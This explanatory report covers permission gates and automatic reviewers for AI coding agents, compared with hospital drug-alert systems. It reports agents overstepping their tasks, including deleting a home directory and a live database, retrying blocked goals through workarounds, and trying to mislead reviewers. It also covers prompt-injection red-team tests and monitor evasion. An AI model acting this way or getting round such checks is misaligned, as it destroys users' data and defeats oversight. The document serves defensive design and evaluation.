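Looking up a fact takes a gate almost no time or money. A model that reasons about an action takes longer and costs money, and an operator needs about half a minute to read a request properly. It makes sense to use them in that order, so that each step handles only what the earlier ones could not settle. The owner has to decide what happens if the last check still flags an action. The gate can refuse the action, require a password or a reason, send it to someone other than the operator, or return it to the agent with an explanation.

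### Fixed limits first

OpenAI's Codex shows how much a fixed limit can settle. In its default mode, Codex can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. To go beyond this sandbox, it has to request approval. Auto-review sends those requests to a second agent instead of the user. Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use:

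- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7.
- After the denials, Codex found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

The user received three prompts with Auto-review. Manual approval would have produced 720, which would have taken more than six hours to read at 33 seconds each.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation advises owners to adjust the sandbox first if too many routine requests reach the reviewer, for example by adding a scratch folder or a rule for one specific test command. A rule that allows everything beginning with "python" would remove the boundary that the reviewer is supposed to guard. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company handles its own network access similarly, allowing expected destinations, blocking unwanted ones and requiring approval only for unfamiliar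 ones.

However, the reviewer never examines what happens inside the sandbox. If the chosen folder holds the only copy of someone's work, Codex can delete that copy without a review. The owner should therefore give the agent access only to things that can be recovered.

Running an agent with neither a sandbox nor Auto-review is riskier. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access without either protection. The model tried to redefine the home directory variable so that it could use a temporary folder, and mistakenly deleted the real home directory.

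Fixed prohibitions should also apply before any model judges an action. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, describes how engineers at the self-driving company Nuro use their settings to forbid the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it. Auto mode's classifier then cannot allow one by mistake.

### Auto mode's two stages

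In the design Anthropic published in March 2026, auto mode's classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter. A model reads the operator's messages and the agent's tool calls, then answers yes or no to whether the action should be blocked, without writing out any reasoning. It is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it answers no, the action runs.

An action goes through the slower second stage only if the first stage flags it. The second stage changes only the final instruction, which now tells the model to reason carefully before it decides, so the system can reuse the processing from the first stage.

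Anthropic tested the design on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The table scales the overeager actions to 100.

| | Harmless calls | Overeager actions | Attempted leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the fast filter | 850 | About 93 | 982 |
| Blocked after the second stage | 40 | About 83 | 943 |

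The second stage cleared 810 of the 850 false flags, or 95%. It also cleared about 10 of the 93 correct ones, or 11%. Let *f*₁ and *m*₁ be the first stage's false positive and miss rates, and let *f*₂ and *m*₂ be the same rates for the second stage, measured only on what it receives. The rates for the whole gate are then:

- false positive rate: *f*₁ × *f*₂ = 8.5% × 4.7% = 0.4%
- miss rate: *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂ = 6.6% + 93.4% × 11.1% = 17%

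A second stage of this kind can only release actions the filter has flagged, so it can't catch anything the filter missed. The filter therefore has to err toward flagging too much, since the second stage can easily correct false flags.

Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how rare harmful actions are. Suppose an agent takes 10 overeager actions alongside 10,000 harmless ones. The filter alone would raise about 859 flags, 1% of them correct. After the second stage, about 48 flags would remain, 17% of them correct, but one more overeager action would get through. A person would need almost eight hours to read the filter's flags and less than half an hour to read those left after the second stage.

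The miss rates are much less certain than the false positive rate. With 52 cases, the rise from 6.6% to 17% is only five or six actions. Anthropic also tuned the filter on those cases, so its miss rate on new ones is probably higher. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

### False blocks over a long run

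An agent can take hundreds of actions in one run, so even a false positive rate of 0.4% can cause a false block in most long runs. If each harmless action has the same independent chance *f* of a false block, the chance of at least one false block in *n* harmless actions is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For 500 actions at 0.4%, that is 1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰, or 87%. A run of that length would have two false blocks on average.

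How much false positives matter depends on what a block does. One Nuro engineer told Vorwerck about starting an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. If such a run involved 500 checked actions and any block ended it, only about one run in eight would finish at the published false positive rate. For nine in ten to finish, the rate would have to fall to about 0.02%, a twentieth of the published figure. If a false block only made the agent retry once, two in a night would hardly matter.

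In practice, false blocks probably cluster. An agent that needs a storage service missing from the trusted list will hit the same block repeatedly. Fewer runs would then have any false blocks, but the affected runs would have many, and retrying wouldn't help until someone corrected the list.

False blocks alone could also account for the denials in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session in which 26 harmless actions are checked has a 10% chance of at least one false block.

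### A near-hard stop on trial

The warfarin delays mentioned earlier, which show the harm a refusal can do, come from a randomized trial that began in August 2006 at two hospitals affiliated with the University of Pennsylvania. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe how they and their colleagues randomly assigned 1,971 doctors and nurse practitioners to a new alert or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist telephoned the prescriber about the risk.

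The alert blocked any order that would combine warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Prescribers saw a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. They could get past the alert by calling the pharmacy or by entering prevention of a particular type of pneumonia as the reason for the antibiotic. They entered that reason only seven times.

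The alert changed prescribing considerably. After 57% of the 194 alerts, the prescriber did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the control group, this happened after 13.5% of the 148 orders that would have triggered an alert. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

The alerts involved 52 patients, and four of them went without a drug they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two waited for warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The researchers found no infection or blood clot that these delays could have caused, but the hospitals' ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The board had earlier questioned whether withholding the alert from the control group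 was ethical.

Four in 52 is about 8%, but with so few patients the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 19%. The trial did not establish whether the alert prevented any bleeding, so it is unclear whether any benefit justified the delays.

Powers and colleagues reviewed research on hard stops in 2018. According to TechTarget, they concluded that hard stops have an important role, but that their possible harms need careful assessment and users should be involved throughout the design. In one study they reviewed, clinicians accepted hard stops well, probably because they seldom met one. Passive alerts, which don't interrupt, aren't an obvious replacement. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, every study of passive alerts was positive, but only alerts that interrupt had randomized evidence.

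A hard stop on an agent usually does less harm than one on a medication order, unless it interrupts a sequence of commands. If an agent takes a service offline to change its database and the gate blocks the command that brings the service back, the block keeps the service down. An owner can reduce this risk by having the gate check the whole sequence before the first step and by exempting commands that only restore an earlier state.

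### Passwords and typed reasons

Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan used alerts to stop doctors from combining drugs whose package inserts warn against it. To override an alert, a doctor had to get a password from a pharmacist, which changed daily, and then choose a reason. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) analyzed a year of these alerts in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*.

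The log contained 1,449 alerts, but only 170 remained after the researchers merged repeats for the same doctor, patient and drug pair. Some repeats came from doctors who clicked "cancel" to dismiss the alert and then found they had cancelled the order. Of the 170 orders, doctors cancelled 59 and obtained a password for 111, an override rate of 65.3%. That is within the usual range for alerts that need only a click.

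The high rate doesn't mean the doctors were wrong. They most often overrode the alert for a pair of cholesterol drugs, and the patients' records showed no incident from any of the 111 combinations for up to 28 months. With so few cases, though, the true rate of harm could be almost 3%. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 59 cancellations the password caused.

The required reasons gave almost no information, because doctors chose "others" nearly every time. In Shanghai, too, typing a reason did little to make doctors reconsider.

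For agents, a password can serve a different purpose, which is to prove that a person took part in an approval, though not that they read the request. An agent that controls the operator's computer might be able to click on its own approval prompt or edit its own permissions, but it can't supply a code that reaches only the operator's phone. Requiring such a code is worth the trouble for a few very dangerous actions, such as deleting a live database, but is a nuisance for anything that happens daily.

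### Sending the alert to someone better placed

An alert can also go to a different person. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 articles on how the design of medication alerts affects whether prescribers follow them. It excluded hard stops. In the 22 studies that checked patients' charts for a change to the prescription, prescribers followed 38.67% of pop-up alerts that interrupted them and 61.57% of advice delivered in other ways.

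Of the other ways, only sending the alert to a pharmacist, who then advised the prescriber, seemed to help. Pop-ups that ranked the risk, offered a shortcut for a common correction or required a reason were not obviously better. Hussain and colleagues suggest three explanations: pharmacists deliver advice more politely than a pop-up does, they do the detailed checking for the prescriber, and they filter out alerts that don't matter for the patient.

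The evidence is thin, because only four of the studies sent alerts to pharmacists. Those alerts concerned matters such as antibiotic choice and doses for patients with poor kidney function, where advice may be easier to accept. If pharmacists passed on only the best alerts, acceptance would probably be higher no matter who delivered them. The Philadelphia trial also suggests the opposite, since its control group rarely changed the order after pharmacists telephoned, though ten minutes may have been too short to capture the effect of a call.

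Filtering is the most useful of the three explanations for a gate's owner, because a pharmacist who discards irrelevant alerts does the same job as auto mode's second stage. A pharmacist also knows things the prescriber may not, and someone else often knows things an agent's operator doesn't. If the agent tries to cancel a colleague's job, the colleague can say at once whether it still matters. If it tries to change a live system, the engineer on duty knows what depends on that system. Sending them the request takes their time and may leave the agent waiting, so it suits rare actions that affect other people's work.

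### Returning the denial to the agent

When auto mode denies an agent's action, it returns the denial to the agent instead of asking a person, an option that hospitals lack. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro built a check in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. In a run of 500 actions, that would mean 50 requests.

The agent receives the denial instead of the action's result. The denial includes the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer path without trying to get around the boundary. Codex receives a similar message. According to OpenAI, the message forbids pursuing the same outcome through a workaround or indirect execution, and allows Codex only to take a "materially safer alternative" or ask the user a question. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than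 half of denials in OpenAI's internal use.

Suppose an agent fails to upload a report to an internal drive and tries to publish it on a public site instead. If the agent is refused without a reason, it might try another public site. If the refusal includes the reason, that the report must stay inside the company, the agent can ask for access to the drive or save the file locally.

The weakness of this approach is that every denial gives the agent another attempt. If an agent keeps pursuing the same harmful result and the gate misses 17% of such actions, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. This figure is probably too high because it assumes the attempts are independent, and variations on one action tend to fail for the same reason. But the calculation shows why the number of attempts needs a limit. OpenAI also monitors Codex for attempts to game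 the reviewer.

Sometimes the user does want the blocked action. In Codex, the user can open a list of recent denials and approve one. The approval covers a single retry of that exact action. The reviewer still checks the retry and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. This is much safer than a "don't ask again" button, which turns one decision into a permanent rule.

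### When to stop the agent

Claude Code's auto mode stops retrying after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. It then falls back to manual approvals if the operator is present, or ends the run if it is unattended. Codex interrupts its current turn after three consecutive denials, or after ten in the last 50 reviews.

If the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, the chance that it blocks any three particular harmless actions by coincidence is about one in 16 million. Three blocks in a row therefore mean either that a rule is wrong for this task or that the agent is trying to do something it shouldn't, and a person should look in both cases.

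The second limit is necessary because one approved action resets Codex's count of consecutive denials. An agent could alternate blocked attempts with harmless steps and never reach three denials in a row. Auto mode's limit of twenty total denials catches this, but false blocks alone could reach that limit in a long session. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 5,000 harmless checked actions would average twenty false blocks. A rolling window like Codex's avoids that problem because it counts only recent denials, so it seems the better choice for agents that work for days.

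Falling back to manual approval is the weakest part of this arrangement. The operator, who often hasn't followed the session, starts receiving prompts just when the agent has been behaving suspiciously. A list of the blocked attempts and why each was blocked would help more than another prompt showing a single command.

Ending an unattended run is the safe choice for most work, but it can leave a task half done, so the software should first save the agent's work and record which steps it completed. When a reviewer doesn't answer in time, Codex reports a timeout instead of a denial and tells the agent that the timeout does not prove the action unsafe. The action should still wait, to avoid repeating what happened at the hospital in Shanghai, which let prescriptions through when its pharmacists ran out of time.

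### The case for leaving decisions to people

All of this assumes that a model may approve actions on the operator's behalf. Wang and colleagues argued in May 2026 that a model should not make the final decision. Their survey, which ran to April 2026, covered 59 academic papers, 26 security add-ons and the 21 products mentioned earlier. By their count, none of the products automatically checked actions against the user's request, although five papers had proposed ways to do so.

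Their main argument, that a request leaves out information only the user has, will hold however much models improve. Their second is that a model guarding another model may share its weaknesses. If planted text can mislead the agent, similar text may mislead the guard. Wang and colleagues cite research in which models trained as judges became much less accurate on cases unlike their training data, and an attacker will look for such cases. Applying an explicit rule requires no interpretation that an attacker could distort.

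Wang and colleagues also regard the 21 products as a natural experiment, because large companies, startups and volunteer projects had built agents independently and all kept people involved. They infer that these teams had learned from experience that human decisions were more reliable.

They criticize approval prompts in their current form. A single request to reorganize a login module can produce dozens of prompts, and each click on "always allow" widens the agent's permissions with no way to narrow them again. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, which they attribute to overly broad permissions.

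They propose involving people more effectively. People ignored browsers' warnings about insecure websites, but heeded them more after researchers simplified the warnings and showed fewer of them. Similarly, models could draft policies for users to edit, or screen out low-risk actions so that people see only the rest. In one experiment they cite, a system that asked only about risky actions stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%.

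### What auto mode and Auto-review have changed

Auto mode was already an exception to the count of zero, and OpenAI had added Auto-review by the time Wang and colleagues published in May. By the end of April, most of the text that OpenAI's staff processed with the Codex desktop app came from sessions with Auto-review. Auto mode has since spread beyond Claude Code. In October, Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its plans.

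Automatic review is now widely adopted, but people also adopt methods because they are convenient or switched on by default. So neither the April survey nor the later spread is much evidence about safety.

Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review with GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. It approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved and denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. It also denied 99.3% of artificial prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, expose secrets or upload data. That rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, though the researchers considered many of the missed cases too minor to block. These results can't be compared directly with auto mode's 17% miss rate, which comes from real actions.

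Unlike auto mode's classifier, Auto-review receives the results of the agent's tool calls and can occasionally look up a missing fact. This lets it confirm that a job exists and check who owns it, but also exposes it to planted text.

An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026 is relevant to the worry about shared weaknesses. Prompt injections succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% when it had full access. All 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode failed. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks switched off, so most of the gap between the two companies comes from the models themselves. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

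A model can therefore considerably reduce successful attacks on another model, but the objection still applies. OpenAI's own testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it would not reliably stop a model that strategically hides its intentions. Willison, an independent developer, wrote of Anthropic's results that he "would love to believe" the problem is solved for Claude.

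Nothing since April has refuted the argument from missing knowledge, but it shows only that a person has to settle some questions, not that a person should approve every action. In OpenAI's snapshot, three actions in 10,000 ended with a question to the user. A person's knowledge also helps only if they use it, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. For routine work, the evidence favors automatic review with a few well-chosen questions over asking the user to approve every consequential step.

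The balance is different for rare actions with serious consequences. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems, and it conceded in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checks every action carefully. Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed set similar limits. An engineer at Gusto switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each call by hand. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people.

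### Matching the response to the flag

No trial has compared these responses for agents, so the table is a starting point for an owner to test.

| What the gate finds | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The fast filter flags an action, but the second stage clears it | Run it and keep a record | Nearly all such flags are false, and the record helps to find the exceptions. |
| A fact that would settle the matter is missing | Look it up and check again | A lookup is cheaper than a question. |
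| The action exceeds the task, and a safer route exists | Block it and give the agent the reason | A false block costs only a retry. |
| The request has two readings, one of them destructive | Ask the operator to choose | Only the operator knows what they meant. |
| The action affects a colleague's work | Ask the colleague | They know what the action would destroy. |
| The action changes a critical live system | Require approval from the person responsible, with a code the agent can't obtain | The action is rare enough to justify the effort. |
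| The action would send secrets or private code outside | Block it, with no override in the session | Nobody can recall the data. |
| The action only restores something the agent has interrupted | Let it run and tell the operator | A block would prolong the damage. |
| The operator wants an action that the gate blocked | Allow that exact action once, after another check | A permanent rule would also cover cases nobody has considered. |
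| The reviewer does not answer in time | Hold the action and try again | Silence is neither approval nor evidence of danger. |
| Three blocks in a row, or ten in the last 50 checks | Stop and show the operator all the attempts | Either a rule is wrong or the agent is pushing against a boundary. |
| The same pattern when nobody is there | Save the work, record the completed steps and end the run | Nobody can judge whether the agent should continue. |

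## Testing the gate and revising its rules

All of these responses depend on the gate flagging the right actions, so its owner needs to know how often it does before anyone relies on it. Learning this from real use is slow, because harmful actions are rare and many go unnoticed. Hospitals can test their order checks more quickly by entering dangerous orders for invented patients.

### Invented patients and real errors

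The Leapfrog Group, a US nonprofit founded by large employers and other buyers of health care, has included such a test in its annual hospital survey since 2008. Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, describe the procedure:

1. The hospital downloads a set of invented patients, complete with diagnoses and laboratory results, and enters them in its working order system like real admissions.
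2. A clinician who knows the system enters the test orders and writes down every alert, message or block that appears.
3. Someone at the hospital copies these responses into an online form, which returns a score immediately.

Almost all the dangerous orders come from real cases in which a drug injured or killed a patient. The test also contains control orders that should produce no alert, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many alerts on them.

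| Average score | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All dangerous orders | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Drug allergy (basic) | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Drug unsuitable for a diagnosis (advanced) | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Basic checks compare an order with an allergy, another drug or a standard dose. Advanced checks mostly need other facts about the patient, such as age or kidney function, and in 2018 they still failed more than half the time. The number of hospitals taking the test rose from 157 to 1,812 over the period, so part of the change may be due to the hospitals that joined later.

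According to Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026), 90% of hospitals met the group's standard for order entry in 2025, up from 66% in 2018. The standard is lenient enough that a hospital can pass while its software mishandles two in five test orders, because Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) sets the pass mark at 60%.

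Some evidence links higher scores to less harm. Classen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which each additional five points was associated with four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions. But hospitals that configure their alerts carefully may also be careful in other ways, so the alerts may not account for the whole difference.

### A score that favored extra alerts

If a test contains only dangerous orders, software that alerts on every order gets full marks. Leapfrog's test included some harmless "nuisance" orders to discourage this, but they did not count towards the overall score, according to *Ensuring Safe Performance of Electronic Health Records* (Bates, Newark and colleagues, 2019).

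*The tradeoffs between safety and alert fatigue* (Co, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) examined the results of 1,599 hospitals that took the test in both 2017 and 2018. The average overall score rose from 58.1% to 66.2%. Performance on potentially fatal orders rose less, from 78.8% to 83.0%, and performance on nuisance orders hardly changed (89.0% and 89.7%). Hospitals that wrongly alerted on at least one nuisance order scored about three points higher overall.

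The three-point advantage is small. More worryingly, hospitals did not seem to be dealing with the deadliest orders first, since about one potentially fatal order in six still produced no alert.

Leapfrog has since made harmless combinations one of eight scored categories (*2026 Leapfrog Hospital Survey*, 2026). This helps only a little, because if the categories were equal in size, software that alerted on every order in them would still score 88%. Only the control orders would reveal the problem. The results page lists any potentially fatal orders that the software missed, but a hospital can still pass if its software missed one.

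The owner of a gate should therefore report the miss rate and the false positive rate separately, without averaging them. The most dangerous actions need their own pass mark, which should be that the gate lets none of them through.

### Testing the gate as installed

In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) ran Leapfrog's test on Medi-Span, a commercial database of drug rules, with every alert switched on. Medi-Span scored 94%, while hospitals using it averaged 65.7% in 2018, with scores from 24.2% to 100%. For drugs unsuitable at the patient's age, Medi-Span scored 100% and the hospitals averaged 22%. The brand of ordering system explained only about 0.1% of the variation between hospitals.

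Some of the gap is probably deliberate, because hospitals switch off alerts to interrupt prescribers less, and the comparison did not count that as a benefit. But the hospitals also missed 18.8% of the potentially fatal orders, all of which the full database caught. Two of the five authors work for the company that sells Medi-Span, and that company has an interest in finding that its customers' settings are to blame.

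A gate's vendor can likewise publish a miss rate only for the settings it tested. Adding trusted destinations, standing rules and exceptions may change the miss rate a lot, so a team needs to test the gate with all its local settings in place.

### Building a test set

The most informative cases come in pairs, in which the action is nearly the same and one fact changes the correct answer.

| What differs | The gate should stop | The gate should allow |
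|---|---|---|
| Destination | Push the project's code to a public repository | Push it to the team's private repository |
| State | Reset a project that has uncommitted work | Reset a project that has none |
| Ownership | Cancel a colleague's job with a similar name | Cancel the operator's job by the number they gave |
| Authorization | Force-push after "clean up the PR" | Force-push to a branch after the operator asked for exactly that |
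| Obstacle | Try a password from another file after a login fails | Use the password the operator supplied for this login |
| Content | Run a script that empties shared storage | Run a script that deletes its own temporary files |

A gate that recognizes only the command gets one case in each pair wrong. Scoring by pairs, with credit only if both answers are right, makes this obvious because the gate scores zero. A gate that guessed at random would get half the cases right but only a quarter of the pairs.

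An owner can build the set in five steps:

1. **Collect real incidents.** Start with harmful actions from the team's own logs, including ones that an operator refused, and add published cases.
2. **Write a harmless twin for each.** Change one fact and leave the rest of the session alone.
3. **Vary the form.** Write the same operation in several ways, since a fixed rule may recognize only one of them.
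4. **Lock some cases away.** Use one part of the set to adjust the rules and keep the other for the final test. Leapfrog draws a slightly different test for each hospital for much the same reason.
5. **Disarm the commands.** Run everything in a copy of the environment, or record the gate's decision without running the action, so that a miss does no damage.

The harmless twins are deliberately hard, so the gate will block a larger share of them than of harmless actions in daily work. To estimate the everyday false positive rate, the owner also needs a random sample of ordinary actions from the logs. Anthropic used 10,000 of its employees' real tool calls for this purpose.

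### How much a small test can show

Anthropic's set of real overeager actions is much smaller, with only 52 examples, and auto mode missed about nine of them (17%). Anthropic explains that the set is small because each example requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label the attempt.

A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true miss rates that fit such a result. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of cases and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

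[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 9 misses in 52, this gives 19.6% plus or minus 10.2 points, or roughly 9% to 30%. A more cautious exact method gives the range of 8% to 30% mentioned earlier. On this evidence, auto mode could be missing anywhere from one in eleven overeager actions to nearly one in three. With 90 misses in 520 cases, the range would narrow to between 14% and 21%. Halving the range takes about four times as many cases.

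A small test is even less useful for judging a change to the rules. Suppose the owner revises the gate and runs the same 52 cases again. Only the cases on which the two versions disagree help show which is better. If the new version catches five of the nine actions the old one missed, and still catches everything the old one caught, the owner couldn't be sure the gate had improved, because luck alone would produce a result that one-sided about 6% of the time (2 × ½⁵). Catching six would lower that figure to about 3%.

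Running each case many times shows how consistent the gate is on those cases, but an owner who wants to know how it handles other situations needs to test more situations.

### Deciding what counts as harmful

A miss rate also depends on the labels. If the operator had in fact permitted four of the nine missed actions, the miss rate would fall from 17% to 10% (5 of 48) without any change to the gate.

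Agreement between reviewers is one sign of whether labels are reliable. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Suppose two reviewers each call 80% of actions harmless. They would agree on 68% of actions by chance, so if they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (84 − 68) / (100 − 68), or 0.5.

In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, clinicians who judged overrides agreed with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97. Turan had a language model play three reviewers and sort 125 agent actions into safe, needing approval, or to be blocked by the gate. The kappa among the three was only 0.52. The cautious reviewer and the strict compliance reviewer agreed fairly well (0.71), but the pragmatic reviewer agreed much less with either the compliance reviewer (0.47) or the cautious one (0.42). The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 actions safe, compared with only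 45 for the cautious reviewer.

This difference doesn't show that agents' actions are harder to judge than prescriptions. Turan gave the reviewers different attitudes to risk and chose many cases because they were hard. The clinicians used written criteria for each type of alert, revised them until they agreed, and settled the remaining disputes by discussion. Medical judgements can be inconsistent too, as the physicians' low agreement in the Penda study showed.

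Two people should label each case separately, using criteria they wrote beforehand, and then discuss their disagreements. Some cases will remain disputed because the request was ambiguous. These should go in a separate group, where the gate passes the test if it asks the operator. For actions from real sessions, the operator can often say what they meant, although someone who has just lost a database may misremember the request.

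### Finding misses that nobody reported

A test set can contain only the kinds of mistake that somebody has thought of. To find others, the owner has to search the records of real work, and can use a method from a study of orders placed for the wrong patient.

A prescriber with several charts open can easily order a drug for the wrong person. Many notice within minutes, cancel the order and reenter it for the right patient, and almost none would file a report. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, searched for this pattern. ECRI, a patient safety organization, gives the exact rule in its summary *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012): an order counted if the prescriber withdrew it within ten minutes and placed it for another patient within the next ten.

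The researchers then checked whether events that fit the pattern were real wrong-patient orders. Of 223 events, 170 (76.2%) were. They estimated that four hospitals had 5,246 wrong-patient orders in 2009, or about 14 a day.

The outcome was common enough that they could also run a randomized trial of two remedies, covering 901,776 ordering sessions by 4,028 clinicians. An alert that asked clinicians to verify the patient's identity reduced the odds that an order would be withdrawn and re-entered by 16%. Making them re-enter the patient's identification reduced the odds by 40%. Requiring people to type an identifier may also be useful for permission prompts. An operator who has to type the name of a database before an agent deletes it has to look at the name, which clicking "yes" doesn't require.

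The counterpart for an agent is an action that the gate allowed and someone soon undid. Someone might restore a deleted branch, restart a cancelled job, or revoke a permission five minutes after it was granted, or the operator might write "no, I meant the other one". An owner could search the logs for reversals within, say, an hour of the action and have reviewers read a random sample.

Suppose a month's logs contain 400 reversals, and reviewers who read 100 of them find 20 harmful actions that the gate should have stopped. The owner can then estimate about 80 misses for the month, with a 95% range from about 53 to 116. The proportion of reversals that reveal errors will probably be lower than in Adelman and colleagues' study, because agents and programmers routinely undo things they are trying out. Reversals that come with a complaint from the operator, or that restore something the agent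 did not create, are the best to read first.

The method has a serious weakness: it finds only harm that someone noticed and could undo. A leaked password, a permanent deletion and a subtle error in a report leave no reversal in the log. A reversal may also happen outside the agent's session, such as when a colleague restores a file from a backup a week later. The owner needs other ways to find these cases, such as scanning outgoing data for known secrets and listing requests to restore backups.

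Even so, the count is useful for comparing two versions of a gate if the owner assigns sessions to them at random. The comparison could mislead if one version also changed how quickly people notice mistakes. AHRQ's *Leveraging Health IT to Test Solutions* describes plans to extend the hospital measure to wrong doses, drugs, routes and frequencies. Each type of error would need its own pattern and its own check against patients' records.

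### Field results and attacks on auto mode

Besides the experiment with planted commands, Anthropic ran or commissioned three tests of auto mode that show how much a test's design affects what its result means.

The comparison of flagged sessions is the closest to ordinary use. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%), and Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity. The sessions came only from accounts whose holders had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

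Users chose their own mode, so the comparison was not randomized. If they follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, manual sessions will include more of the work where a mistake does serious damage. Anthropic also gives no session counts, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals for the two percentages.

A better study would assign the mode at random, grade all sessions or a random sample of them, and hide the mode from the graders. If serious harm occurred in 1 in 1,000 sessions under one mode and 1 in 2,000 under the other, the study would need about 47,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A vendor could run a study that large, but a single team would have to count a more common outcome, such as reversals.

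Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode against deliberate attacks in a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted artificial harmful actions into records of real coding sessions, covering data leaks, threats related to AI safety and many other kinds of failure. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the environment. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

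The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because the attacks were unseen, this is good evidence that the changes did more than fix the examples Anthropic had been given. An owner who retested only the old misses would never find the new misses. The published results don't include harmless actions, so they can't show whether the stronger classifier also blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, since these attacks were designed to find weaknesses.

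Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection against each Claude model in auto mode, making ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. All 720 attempts against each model failed. If the attempts were independent, the attacks' true success rate against each model would probably be below about 0.4%. But the ten attempts at each scenario have much in common. If the sample is instead counted as 72 scenarios, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still contain an attack that works.

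The test provides even less evidence of what auto mode contributed, because almost no attacks succeeded against these models even with permission checks off. To measure a gate's effect, a tester needs attacks that regularly succeed without it. The attacks in this test had been tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, but a real attacker would tune them against the current model and its gate.

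### What happened when a hospital removed its alerts

Once a gate is in use, its owner will want to remove rules that rarely help. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* reports what happened when Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore switched off its middle level of interaction alerts in January 2014. The share of medication orders with any alert fell from 25.6% in the five months before the change to 16.0% in the five months after. Prescribers cancelled 7.4% of the orders that had an alert, up from 5.3%.

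For orders with a single alert, the study separates the results by type:

| Type of alert | Alerts before | Accepted | Alerts after | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 398 (2.1%) | 4,461 | 175 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 18,544 | 1,429 (7.7%) | 23,290 | 1,799 (7.7%) |
| Drug allergy | 2,274 | 486 (21.4%) | 2,199 | 394 (17.9%) |

Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, but this could have happened without prescribers becoming more attentive. Suppose they had always accepted about 175 of some 4,461 severe alerts (3.9%). They would then have accepted 223 of the other 14,756 (1.5%). Removing those other alerts would raise the average to 3.9% even if nobody changed their behavior. Acceptance also did not improve for duplicate alerts and fell for allergy alerts, which is evidence against greater attention.

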